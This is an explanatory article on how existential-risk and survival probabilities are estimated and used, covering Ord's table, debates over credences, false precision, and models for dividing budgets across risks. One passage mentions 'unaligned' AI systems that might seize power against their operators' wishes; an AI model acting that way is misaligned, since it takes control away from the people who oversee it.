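# Estimating and improving humanity's odds of survival, and the problem of false precision

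## What a survival probability is, and the best-known estimates

A survival probability is the chance that humanity gets through a stated period without an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction, or a collapse or other loss that permanently destroys most of humanity's future potential. Philosophers, astronomers and forecasters have published such estimates since at least the 1990s, usually as the chance of catastrophe. A risk of 1 in 6 is a survival probability of 5 in 6, or about 83 per cent. People who study these threats use the numbers to compare dangers and to argue over how much governments and donors should spend on each. Humanity has never gone extinct, so nobody can calculate these numbers from past cases, and people disagree about what they mean and how far to trust them.

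The best-known figure comes from *The Precipice* (2020), by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord surveys the science of each threat and gives, in one table, his own estimate of the chance that it will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. The entries below follow the public database of such estimates that Michael Aird (2020) compiled while working with the research group Convergence Analysis.

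| Source of risk | Ord's estimate, next 100 years | Per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Stellar explosion | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.0000001 |
| Asteroid or comet impact | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.0001 |
| Supervolcanic eruption | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| **All natural risks** | **1 in 10,000** | **0.01** |
| "Naturally" arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
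| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1 |
| Other anthropogenic risks | 1 in 50 | 2 |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3 |
| Unforeseen anthropogenic risks | 1 in 30 | 3 |
| Unaligned artificial intelligence | 1 in 10 | 10 |
| **All anthropogenic risks** | **1 in 6** | **17** |
| **Total** | **1 in 6** | **17** |

Anthropogenic risks arise from human activity. The "other" anthropogenic risks include nanotechnology, lasting dystopias and radical scientific experiments. Ord considers natural risks too small to change the total, while artificial intelligence alone accounts for more than half of it. Looking past this century, he gives about even odds that humanity avoids every existential catastrophe and achieves something close to the best future open to it. People in AI safety call their own estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe their "p(doom)", and often quote it without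 stating the period it covers or what counts as a catastrophe.

### Outcome, period and response

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes extinction, unrecoverable collapse and unrecoverable dystopia. His 1 in 6 covers all of them, so his figure for extinction alone must be lower. Readers easily miss this distinction. In *#72*, a podcast interview with Ord (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), one of the interviewers introduced his table as a list of chances of human extinction. Ord also explained there that he dates a catastrophe to the last moment when people could still have prevented it. If the climate passed a point of no return in 2110 and civilisation fell in 2300, Ord would count the catastrophe within the hundred years his estimate covers.

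Even a careful definition of existential catastrophe leaves room for dispute. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks whether the judgement should be made before or after the fact, and whether what is lost is potential or expected value. Suppose a war leaves a few thousand survivors, who rebuild everything within a millennium even though recovery was very unlikely. In hindsight, we would say the war was not an existential catastrophe, but someone judging on the day it ended might well have said it was. Two forecasters who agree on every fact about the war could therefore report different risks just because they define the term differently.

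The cause in an estimate can be as poorly defined as the outcome. In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* (2020), Aird points out that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned" AI covers. It might mean only systems that seize power against their operators' wishes, or it might also include systems that obey a malicious owner, make catastrophic mistakes while trying to help, or destabilise nuclear deterrence as a side effect. If Ord's 1 in 10 covers only the first kind, his full estimate for AI would be higher.

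Estimates also cover different periods. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote in 2003 that our present civilisation had no better than even odds of surviving to the end of the century. The philosopher John Leslie put the chance of human extinction over the next five centuries at 30 per cent or more. Nick Bostrom, also a philosopher, thought in 2002 that the chance of existential disaster was probably at least 25 per cent, but specified no period. Will MacAskill, an Oxford colleague of Ord's, put existential risk in the twenty-first century at 1 per cent. These figures are not directly comparable. Rees's is for the fall of civilisation, which is not necessarily an existential catastrophe because people can rebuild. Aird calculates that Leslie's 30 per cent comes to about 7 per cent per century if the risk is constant. Some disagreement remains even between Ord and MacAskill, who were estimating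 nearly the same thing over nearly the same period, as Ord's figure is about seventeen times MacAskill's.

It is less obvious whether an estimate allows for what people will do about the danger, and readers probably miss this more often. Ord's estimate does allow for it. He expects that as AI and biotechnology mature, near misses will alarm the public and governments will make serious efforts to reduce the risk, and his numbers already account for those efforts. He told Wiblin and colleagues that his total risk would have been about 1 in 3 if he had assumed "business as usual". He compares the situation to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, one of which he thinks humanity will probably remove in time.

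Ord did not print the higher figure because business as usual is hard to define. It could mean that effort stays at today's level or that it keeps growing at today's rate. A plain probability avoids this problem because it is one's best guess that the event will happen. The drawback is that each entry in the table combines a judgement about a technology with a political forecast. A reader who shares Ord's view of engineered viruses but has less faith in governments should give a number higher than 1 in 30.

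An estimate also applies only to the time when it was made. In *The Precipice revisited*, a lecture on how the main threats had changed since he wrote *The Precipice*, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen with the Russian invasion of Ukraine, and that some other risks had risen while others had fallen.

### Frequency and credence

The word "probability" can mean a frequency or a credence. A frequency is the share of cases in which something happens. For example, a fair die rolled many times lands on three about one time in six. A credence is a person's degree of belief, based on the information they have and written as a probability. Two people can hold different credences about the same event without either having made an arithmetic error. Ord's 1 in 6 is a credence, although it is the same number as the die's frequency.

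In *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (Scientific American, 2024), the Cambridge statistician David Spiegelhalter uses a coin to show that the same number can express both randomness and ignorance. Before flipping it, he asks people for the probability of heads, and they say 50–50. He flips it, looks, covers it and asks again. Most people hesitate, then grudgingly repeat 50–50. Their first answer expresses aleatory uncertainty, which is about a future that nobody can know. Once the coin has landed and Spiegelhalter has seen it, only epistemic uncertainty remains, which is about a fact that one could know but doesn't. Sometimes he uses a two-headed coin, which shows that even the first answer depended on the audience's trust in him.

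Uncertainty about survival is largely epistemic, meaning that research could reduce it, unlike uncertainty about the roll of a fair die. Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that in an average century the chance of a hit by an asteroid ten kilometres across is about 1 in 1.5 million. For the coming century it is at most a hundredth of that, because astronomers have found what they believe are all the asteroids of that size near Earth's orbit and have plotted their paths. The probability fell because astronomers learned more, not because the asteroids changed course. Our ignorance about AI is much deeper, since nobody yet knows how hard it is to keep control of a system more intelligent than its makers. Research could therefore greatly raise or lower the estimated risk from AI.

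### Whether a one-off event has a probability

Steven Stern, a data scientist, disputes Ord's estimate in *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction this century?* (2023). He argues that probability in its traditional sense requires repeated events. One can check a weather forecaster by seeing whether it rained on a sixth of the days when she gave a 1 in 6 chance of rain, but extinction would happen only once. A few threats have parallel events to count, such as the impacts that made the Moon's craters, but for most the estimate remains what Bayesian statisticians call a prior, a starting opinion that has yet to be corrected by evidence. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, Sean ÓhÉigeartaigh also describes "deep uncertainty", because extinction would require events that are either historically very improbable or unprecedented.

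Stern distinguishes calibration from discrimination. Probabilities are calibrated if, for example, things given a 10 per cent chance happen a tenth of the time. They discriminate if likelier things get higher numbers, even if the numbers themselves are wrong. He sees no reason to think Ord's figures are calibrated, and suggests reading them as a ranking of risks, with AI above climate change and climate change above asteroids. He thinks the main merit of "1 in 6" is psychological, because 1 in 100 might feel small enough to ignore, and 1 in 3 might cause panic or sound like raving.

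The blogger Scott Alexander answered objections of this type in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024). He first notes that everyone accepts an expert calling a Mars landing before 2050 "unlikely". But that word covers both a 5 per cent chance and a 25 per cent chance, and a space agency would plan differently for each. A percentage scale is like a vocabulary of a hundred words whose order everybody knows. Spiegelhalter recounts a case that gives this argument some support. In 1961 American military planners gave the Bay of Pigs invasion a 30 per cent chance of success, but in the report that reached President Kennedy this had become "a fair chance". Kennedy let the invasion go ahead, and it failed.

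Alexander's other main argument is that such probabilities are useful. Samotsvety, a team of prize-winning forecasters, might say that a president has a 17 per cent chance of impeachment. That president will be impeached once or not at all, but events the team gives a 17 per cent chance happen about 17 per cent of the time, and an oil trader who relied on its numbers would do better over the years than one who picked numbers at random. If somebody insists that such a figure is not *really* a probability, Alexander is happy to call it a "shmrobability" and use it in exactly the same way.

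The argument from use dates back to at least 1926, when the mathematician Frank Ramsey showed that the laws of probability follow from a person's preferences among gambles. The actuary Bruno de Finetti independently developed a similar theory at about the same time. On this account, a credence of 1 in 6 is roughly a willingness to bet at five to one. Decisions require this kind of number because a ranking of risks is not enough. A government that knows only that AI is more likely than an asteroid to cause a catastrophe cannot tell whether either deserves a tenth of its research budget. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will die out, but paying for a vaccine stockpile is a bet of the same form.

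So Stern's objection casts doubt on the quality of the credences in Ord's table without showing that credences about one-off events are meaningless. Alexander's best evidence does little to remove that doubt. Samotsvety earned its reputation on questions whose answers became known within months or a few years. Forecasts about extinction by 2120 can't be scored in time to be useful, and skill at short-term questions may not carry over to them. Alexander partly concedes this when he says that people hold their probabilities about AI less firmly than those about impeachments.

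Alexander also rejects the demand that a probability should show how much knowledge lies behind it. He gives 50 per cent to a fair coin, to a coin suspected of bias without knowing to which side, and to a wholly unfamiliar process with two outcomes. He argues that the number describes the balance between outcomes, and that anyone who wants to know how much thought went into it can ask. The podcasters Ben Chugg and Vaden Masrani attack this handling of 50 per cent in particular in *Contra Scott Alexander on Probability* (2024). They don't defend the frequency view, so one can share their objection without being a frequentist. Alexander's answer works well enough in conversation, but most people who encounter "1 in 6" in a headline or a speech have nobody to ask.

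### Three forms of false precision

False precision is stating a number more exactly, or with more authority, than the evidence supports. The crudest form is giving too many digits, as in Alexander's example of a person who announces that the probability of a Mars landing by 2050 is exactly 45.11782 per cent. Rounding fixes this, but too much rounding discards information. Alexander cites research in which the last digit of 23 per cent was informative when the forecast came from a superforecaster, a person with a measured record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts. Ord mostly avoids this kind of false precision, since he gives many of his figures as powers of ten. The exception is his distinction between 1 in 30 and 1 in 50, which is finer than his stated margin of error.

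Even a rounded estimate can be given too narrow a range. In the caption to his table, Ord writes that his estimates represent the right order of magnitude (power of ten) and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". These statements are nearly equivalent, because the halfway point between one power of ten and the next on a logarithmic scale is the square root of ten, about 3.2, and anyone who is wrong by more than that should have rounded to a different power. A factor of 3 either way gives a range of about 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 300 for nuclear war, and would give 1 in 18 to 1 in 2 for the total risk.

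In *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates*, Aird's first reaction to Ord's margin of error was "Only a factor of 3?!" He doubts that anyone knows even the order of magnitude of most existential risks, and suspects that this would remain true after a decade of study like Ord's. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI could be a hundred times too high, though it cannot be a hundred times too low. Aird allows that Ord may have meant only that an error of a factor of 3 would not surprise him, without ruling out larger ones. It is also unclear what an "error" in a credence means. A commenter on Aird's post proposed reading the margin as how far new information could move Ord's opinion. Aird accepts that the figures are credences, but is surprised that Ord would expect to move so little.

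Other people's estimates support Aird's point. In *Critical Review of The Precipice* (2020), James Fodor reassessed two of Ord's entries and put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05 per cent, two hundred times lower than Ord's estimate, though he considered only one route to disaster and asked readers not to take his own numbers very seriously. Estimates differ widely even for asteroids, where the physical evidence is best. Stern contrasts Ord's 1 in a million with a calculation by the French scientist Jean-Marc Salotti that gives 1 in 300 million for an extinction-level hit. The definitions differ somewhat in both cases, but hardly enough to explain such large gaps. Fodor points out that lower estimates also weaken Ord's larger thesis, because the claim that humanity is passing through a short and uniquely dangerous period needs the risk to be high. Ord concedes in the interview that at 1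 per cent per century such a period could last a very long time.

The remaining form, a guess presented as a measurement, often arises when someone repeats a number without its caveats. Woroni, the student newspaper of the Australian National University, reported that the British government's Stern Review of 2006 "put the risk of human extinction this century at 9.5 per cent". The review (by a different Stern) was a study of the economics of climate change. To weigh the welfare of future generations against that of the living, its economists assumed a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, which compounds to 9.5 per cent over a century. Aird left the figure out of his database because nobody had meant it as an estimate. The Woroni article also turned Rees's even odds for civilisation into a 50 per cent chance of extinction.

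The people who produce these estimates are often blunter about how rough they are than the people who repeat them. Aird's database includes the AI researcher Paul Christiano's estimate that a failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10 per cent. When Christiano gave the figure, he said he had made it up and added, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers."

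Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that he had "cordoned off" his subjective estimates in a table, apart from the scientific figures in his chapters that a reader "can stand by", and that he did not expect the chapters to compel anyone to accept those estimates. He published them because he thought it almost irresponsible to write a book on these risks and call them only "serious" or "severe", leaving readers to wonder whether he meant one in a million or one in ten. Ord complains that "grave risk" could mean anything from 1 to 99 per cent. The unsigned blog post *The case against assigning probabilities to existential risk* argues in response that, for an unprecedented event, this is probably about as much as anyone knows.

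## The arithmetic of surviving several risks at once

To get through a century, humanity has to survive every threat in it. If the threats are independent, meaning that the outcome of one doesn't affect the probability of the others, the chance of surviving them all is the product of the chances of surviving each. A 90 per cent chance of surviving AI and a 90 per cent chance of surviving engineered viruses give an 81 per cent chance of surviving both. Adding the two 10 per cent risks would give a total risk of 20 per cent instead of 19, because addition double-counts the cases in which both catastrophes happen.

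Adding risks together causes little error when they are small. The risks in Ord's table add up to about 19 per cent, while multiplying the chances of surviving each one gives a total risk of about 18 per cent, close to his own total of 1 in 6. But three risks of 40 per cent each add up to an impossible 120 per cent, while multiplying gives a survival probability of about 22 per cent.

Real threats are seldom fully independent. A world war might prompt one government to release an engineered virus and another to deploy an AI system it had barely tested. If two 10 per cent risks always struck together, the chance of surviving both would be 90 per cent, and if they never did, it would be 80 per cent. The general rule is to multiply the chance of surviving the first risk by the chance of surviving the second given that humanity has survived the first. This requires estimates of how the threats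 are linked, which are even harder to get than estimates of the threats themselves.

### Dividing a budget between risks

Most harms add up, so a city that prevents one of two burglaries halves its losses. Extinction risks are different because humanity must avoid every extinction event to survive, and preventing one of two is not enough. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) works out what this means for a decision-maker dividing a fixed budget among several independent risks.

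Their model describes each risk by two numbers. Baseline survival, *s*, is the chance of surviving the risk if nobody spends anything on it. Addressability, *a*, is how much that chance rises if the whole budget goes to this one risk. Returns are linear, so half the budget buys half the rise, and even the whole budget never removes a risk completely. If the budget is 1 and risk *i* receives the share *v*ᵢ, the quantity to maximise is

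S = (s₁ + a₁v₁) × (s₂ + a₂v₂) × … × (sₙ + aₙvₙ)

Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum without changing which allocation is best. A little extra money for risk *i* then raises the sum at the rate aᵢ / (sᵢ + aᵢvᵢ), or 1 / (sᵢ/aᵢ + vᵢ). This rate depends only on vᵢ, the money the risk has already received, and sᵢ/aᵢ, the ratio of baseline survival to addressability. Elga and colleagues call this ratio the risk's "complacency", because a high value means that the risk is small or that money can do little to reduce it.

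The first money should therefore go to the risk with the lowest ratio. As spending on that risk increases, the return on each extra dollar falls until it equals the return on the risk with the next lowest ratio. Each dollar after that should be split equally between the two, until a third risk becomes worth funding or the money runs out. If the *k* risks with the lowest ratios are funded and the rest get nothing, each funded risk gets an equal share of the budget plus the average ratio among those *k* minus its own ratio.

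Suppose risk A has baseline survival 0.30 and addressability 0.30, a ratio of 1, and risk B has baseline survival 0.525 and addressability 0.35, a ratio of 1.5. The average ratio is 1.25, so A should get 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.75 of the budget and B should get 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25.

| Split of the budget | Chance of surviving A | Chance of surviving B | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing spent | 0.300 | 0.525 | 0.158 |
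| All on B | 0.300 | 0.875 | 0.263 |
| All on A | 0.600 | 0.525 | 0.315 |
| Even split | 0.450 | 0.700 | 0.315 |
| **0.75 on A, 0.25 on B** | **0.525** | **0.613** | **0.322** |

Spending the whole budget on B gives the lowest chance of surviving both risks of any allocation in the table, even though it maximises the *sum* of the two survival chances because B is easier to reduce. The chance of surviving both changes little near the best allocation. An even split puts a quarter of the budget in the wrong place but lowers that chance by less than one percentage point.

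A risk that we are less likely to survive can deserve more money, because overall survival is the product of the separate survival chances and so depends on the factor by which each one grows. Elga and colleagues give the example of two catastrophes with survival chances of 4 and 40 per cent, which make overall survival 1.6 per cent. Raising the 4 to 9 brings overall survival to 3.6 per cent, while raising the 40 to 80 brings it to only 3.2 per cent, even though the second gain is eight times larger in percentage points.

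Ord offers a different rule in *The Precipice*, the "Principle of Proportionality", which *A critique of The Precipice* quotes. When a set of risks are equally tractable, or nobody knows which is more so, the ideal worldwide portfolio gives each risk resources in proportion to its contribution to total risk. The critique criticizes Ord for spending a good part of the book on the probabilities and hardly any on tractability, although he admits that tractability is a key parameter.

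The two rules differ mainly because they assume different returns. If returns are linear and the risks are equally easy to reduce, money goes to the worst risk until another becomes equally worth funding, and small risks may get nothing. A proportional split is right for small risks if each doubling of spending on a risk removes the same share of it, so that the first million does far more than the tenth. Such diminishing returns are common in practice. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective*, a forum post that models policymakers with a fixed budget, assumes them throughout and finds that, at the best allocation, an extra dollar does the same good wherever it is spent.

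### How people divide the money

Elga and colleagues then tested whether people allocate money in this way. They recruited Americans online and asked each to act as the director of an organisation for reducing existential risk, dividing a hypothetical $100 million among three unnamed disasters. Participants saw the probability of each disaster and how much spending the full budget on it would reduce that probability. They were asked to minimise the chance that any of the three occurred. The researchers designed 120 tasks whose best answers ranged from an even split to spending everything on one risk. Each participant did six and explained each choice in writing.

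In the first experiment, in November 2023, 783 of 1,199 recruits finished and passed an attention check. They spread the money too evenly across the three risks. The researchers measured evenness by entropy, which is zero when one risk gets all the money and about 1.10 when all three get the same amount. The participants' allocations averaged 1.03, while the best allocations averaged 0.83.

People gave more money to the more addressable risks, as they should, but they largely failed to favour the risks that humanity was less likely to survive. The researchers measured this by fitting a simple rule of thumb that weights baseline survival and addressability separately. Participants' choices implied a weight of 0.97 on survival and 2.39 on addressability, while the best allocations implied weights of 3.63 and 2.98. Participants therefore gave addressability about four-fifths of the weight it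 had in the best allocations, and baseline survival about a quarter.

The rule of thumb matched people's average allocations better than the optimal formula did, with a correlation of 0.84 against 0.74. Some of that advantage comes from its two adjustable weights, but it survives a correction for them. The researchers also checked whether people had misread the task and tried to maximise the sum of the survival chances. That would have meant putting everything on the most addressable risk, which the participants did not do.

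Participants may simply have found the ratio hard to work out from the numbers on the screen. A second experiment, in January 2024, tested this with the same 120 tasks and two new groups. One group, of 797 people, read the chances of *avoiding* each disaster rather than the chances of it happening. The other, of 492, also saw the factor by which the full budget would multiply each chance of survival. That factor is one plus the ratio of addressability to baseline survival, so the risk with the largest factor is always the one to fund first. The two experiments had 2,072 participants in total.

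Neither version helped. Average allocations for each task were similar to those in the first experiment, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.90, and they correlated less with the best allocations than before, at 0.52 in both groups. The multiplying factors seem to have confused people, since 59 per cent of that group failed the attention check, compared with about a third in the other conditions. Even those who passed, who had presumably understood the task best, did not allocate well.

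One of the statistical tests behind this finding compared the average share of the budget per risk under the different framings. Three shares that add up to one always average a third, so the difference was bound to be zero. The correlations are better evidence, and so is a regression designed for shares that add up to one, which also showed no significant effect of framing.

The researchers conclude that showing decision-makers a list of projects with each one's risk reduction is a mistake, although it seems natural. They suggest offering a choice between complete budgets instead, each labelled with its effect on overall risk. They did not test this, but people would at least not have to do the multiplication themselves.

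Elga and colleagues say that someone should repeat the study with policymakers before drawing strong conclusions about governments. They don't know why people settled on this rule of thumb, and think that concrete threats, risks on different timescales or other ways of presenting the numbers might change the result. They also say that the study's assumption of linear returns is unrealistic in most situations. Diminishing returns favour spreading money around, so the finding about evenness may reflect a habit that serves participants well outside the laboratory.

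The tasks also involved very high risks. When Elga summarised the study on a forum, a commenter pointed out that the disasters in the paper's illustrative task had probabilities of 98, 91 and 57 per cent. Humanity's chance of surviving all three was under 0.08 per cent. The commenter thought the real chance of avoiding extinction in the near term was close to 100 per cent, in which case one can add up the reductions in each risk.

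Elga largely agreed, and noted that Ord makes the same point in an appendix to *The Precipice*. He considered two risks with survival chances s₁ and s₂. Raising the first chance by a small amount *x* adds x × s₂ to overall survival, and raising the second by the same amount adds x × s₁, so the first improvement is worth s₂/s₁ times as much as the second. If the chances are 90 and 99 per cent, a small improvement to the lower one is worth 10 per cent more than the same improvement to the higher one. If they are 80 and 99 per cent, it is worth about 24 per cent more.

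On Ord's figures, cutting the risk from AI by one percentage point is worth only about 7 per cent more than cutting the risk from engineered pandemics by the same amount. Nobody can estimate the cost of either reduction to within 7 per cent, so for Ord the baselines hardly matter, and the choice depends on how easily each risk can be reduced. Someone who agrees with Ord about pandemics but gives AI a 90 per cent chance of causing catastrophe should value the AI reduction nearly ten times as much as the pandemic one. The participants' neglect of baseline survival would therefore be a serious error only for people who think one of the risks is very high.

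### Maxipok

Elga's model assumes that overall survival is the right thing to maximise. Nick Bostrom has defended this assumption with a rule of thumb he calls maxipok, short for "maximise the probability of an OK outcome", where an OK outcome is one that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule is meant for people trying to do good impartially, without favouring their own country or generation. Bostrom argues that if vastly more people could live in the future than have lived so far, almost any improvement to life today looks small compared with a slightly better chance that those people will exist.

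*Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research group that studies the long-term effects of AI, argues against the rule with an imagined case. Advanced bioweapons give small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. That government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1 per cent to zero. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural diversity, making civilisation 5 per cent less valuable at all future times.

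Maxipok favours the world government, although accepting it has a lower expected value (0.95) than refusing it (0.99), where an unimpaired future is worth 1. Forethought divides an action's effect into "existential impact", which comes from changing the chance of catastrophe, and "trajectory impact", which comes from changing how good the future is if there is no catastrophe. Accepting the world government has an existential impact of +0.01 and a trajectory impact of −0.05. A permanent loss of 5 per cent is too small to count as an existential catastrophe, so it does not change the probability of survival.

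Bostrom can reply that a lasting 5 per cent loss hardly ever happens, because a civilisation that survives in decent shape goes on to repair its faults. He wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would eventually converge on the best path. Forethought doubts this. A dictator with permanent control of the world might learn what is morally best and not care, or might deliberately avoid learning it. Future resources could also end up divided among groups with very different values, which would produce middling futures.

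The dispute is hard to settle because it depends on what people with unimaginable resources will want, but it limits when a survival probability is useful. The probability is a good guide for comparing a vaccine stockpile with an asteroid survey, since neither is likely to change what kind of society survives. Proposals that increase safety through surveillance or concentrated power could change that, so the probability is a poor guide to them.

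### Counting in log odds

Maxipok can also be discouraging. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks humanity is very likely to die because nobody will learn in time how to control advanced AI. In a mostly serious piece published on April Fool's Day 2022, he wrote that staying motivated is hard at such low odds, since doubling the chance of survival only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He proposed that people measure their work by how much it raises humanity's log odds of survival, and called this helping humanity "die with dignity".

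Log odds are the logarithm of the chance of survival divided by the chance of failure. In base 2, the unit is a bit, and each doubling of the odds adds one. Raising the chance of survival from 1 to 2 per cent adds about one bit, as does raising it from 50 to 67 per cent or from 80 to 89, although the gains in percentage points are 1, 17 and 9. Suppose survival starts at 0.1 per cent and ten successive projects each double the odds. The first adds only a tenth of a percentage point and the last adds about 17, bringing the chance of survival to just over 50 per cent. In log odds they all count the same, which seems fair, because the last project would have achieved very little without the other nine.

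Jeffrey Ladish's reply, *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), accepts the measure but objects to the slogan. He thinks "dying with dignity" suggests a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He prefers "play to your outs", an expression from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is losing badly works out which unlikely draws (the "outs") would still win the game, and plays as though one of them will come. Ladish says this is the same strategy as Yudkowsky's with a different mindset. He worries that constant talk of failure stops people from looking for plans, and mentions a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from it.

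Several commenters thought Ladish's slogan had problems too. A Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, but nobody has a list of the ways humanity might survive AI, and people who fix on one supposed out may wreck others they haven't noticed. They may also talk themselves into reckless schemes because nothing else seems to work. Ladish replied that most such schemes are bad plans, and that anyone who knows of no outs should spend their time looking for some.

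If the starting probability is known, it makes no difference to decisions whether one uses probability or log odds. Log odds always rise with probability, so whichever action gives the higher survival probability also gives the higher log odds. When the starting probability is uncertain and one averages over the possibilities, the action with the higher average probability may not have the higher average log odds.

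Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, a hard one where the chance of survival is 1 per cent and an easier one where it is 50 per cent. Project X would raise survival from 1 to 3 per cent in the hard world, and Project Y would raise it from 50 to 55 per cent in the easier one. Neither project would have any effect in the other world.

| | Overall survival probability | Average gain in percentage points | Average gain in log odds (bits) |
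|---|---|---|---|
| Neither project | 25.5% | – | – |
| Project X (1% to 3%) | 26.5% | 1.0 | 0.81 |
| Project Y (50% to 55%) | 28.0% | 2.5 | 0.14 |

Y is better for humanity's survival because it leaves a 28 per cent chance, compared with 26.5 per cent for X. Measured by probability, Y is two and a half times as good as X, but measured by average log odds, X is more than five times as good as Y. Averaging the probabilities first and then converting to log odds ranks Y above X again, so the error comes from averaging the log odds.

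Average log odds have other strange properties. Before anyone knows which world is real, the overall chance of survival is 25.5 per cent, or about −1.5 bits. If researchers find out, the score falls to −6.6 bits in the hard world and rises to zero in the easier one, an average of −3.3. The discovery therefore lowers the expected score, even though it doesn't by itself change anyone's chance of survival and usually lets people plan better. Going from 99 to 99.9 per cent also counts for more than three bits, over ten times as much as going from 50 to 55.

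Log odds still have some merit as a guide to day-to-day work. The usual comparison is with a gambler who expects to make many more bets and so thinks in fractions of the bankroll. Suppose that other people's later work will double the odds of survival five more times in either world. In the hard world, the chance of survival then grows from 1 per cent to about 24 per cent without project X and to about 50 per cent with it. In the easier world, it grows from 50 per cent to about 97 per cent with or without project Y. Project X is now much better than project Y even when measured by plain probability.

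The choice between X and Y depends on what the starting figures include. If "1 per cent" describes the position before others have done their part, tripling it is a large contribution. If it is a forecast of the final outcome that already allows for everyone's future efforts, as Ord's estimates do, tripling it adds only two percentage points, and it would be a mistake to count those efforts again.

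### Risk that returns every century

The product rule also applies over time. If humanity faced Ord's risk of 1 in 6 every century, it would have about a 16 per cent chance of surviving a thousand years. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward* (2023), argues that this undermines the common view that high existential risk makes reducing it especially important.

He begins with a simple model taken from Ord, in which every century of human life has the same value, *v*, and the same risk of catastrophe, *r*, and every catastrophe causes extinction. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r)/r. The future is worth four centuries of human life if the risk is 20 per cent per century, and nearly a thousand if it is 0.1 per cent.

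Suppose that people can halve the risk in this century but not in later ones. If the risk is 20 per cent per century, halving it adds ten percentage points to the chance of surviving this century. Surviving gives them this century and an expected four more, so the action is worth a tenth of five centuries, or half a century. If the risk is 2 per cent, halving it adds only one percentage point, but surviving is worth fifty centuries, and a hundredth of fifty is also a half. In general, whatever the level of risk, removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk is worth *f* × *v*, where *v* is the value of one century, so it can never be worth more than one century.

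Halving a 20 per cent risk may be harder than halving a 2 per cent risk, so it may be fairer to compare reductions in percentage points, but doing so weakens the pessimist's case further. Taking one point off a 20 per cent risk is worth a twentieth of a century, compared with half a century for a 2 per cent risk.

Thorstad then relaxes the assumptions to see whether pessimists can recover the enormous values they often claim for this work. If value grows linearly, so that the hundredth century is worth a hundred times the first, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth half of the present century's value when the risk is 20 per cent, and 50 times that value when it is 0.2 per cent. With quadratic growth, where the hundredth century is worth ten thousand times the first, the figures are 4.5 and 49,950. Faster growth makes the work more valuable on either estimate of risk, but far more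 so on the optimist's 0.2 per cent. Without growth, even an action that cut a constant 20 per cent risk by a tenth in *every* future century would be worth only five-ninths of the present century's value.

The pessimist's position would be defensible if risk is high now but soon falls to almost nothing. This is the "time of perils" hypothesis, which is associated with the astronomer Carl Sagan and which Ord holds in some version. Thorstad calculates the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if risk stays at 20 per cent per century during the perilous period and then drops. The values below are multiples of the value of the present century.

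| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 5 centuries | 10 centuries | 20 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

The value of reducing today's risk is large only if the danger passes quickly and later centuries are also very safe. Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20 per cent daily chance of dying. One will be safe after the weekend, and should do almost anything to survive until then. The other will be safe only after a year and will almost certainly die before then, so he does better to enjoy the days he has.

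Whether risk will fall in this way is an empirical question, and Thorstad thinks the usual reasons for expecting it to fall are weak. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will grow wiser, but say little about how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but these contribute almost nothing to pessimists' estimates. In the near term, settlement would do much less to stop an engineered virus or a hostile AI from spreading between planets.

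Thorstad takes an economic argument more seriously. As people become richer, further consumption matters less to them and protecting their lives matters more, so a rich society should spend an increasing share of its income on safety. Risk would first rise and then fall. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar pattern some economists have proposed for pollution. They add that faster technological progress could lower the total risk, because humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage. Responding to an earlier version by Aschenbrenner, Thorstad objected that it treated consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists mostly fear new technology. He also doubted that governments would spend anything like the ideal amount. The 2024 version treats technology as the source of danger, and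 accepts that acceleration can increase risk if policy fails badly enough.

Thorstad sets aside the argument that advanced AI could end the time of perils by managing every other danger. Many pessimists see this as the main reason to expect a safe future, since they regard the arrival of such AI as a one-time risk that humanity will either survive or not. Someone who believes this can accept all of Thorstad's mathematics and still put great value on reducing the risk from AI.

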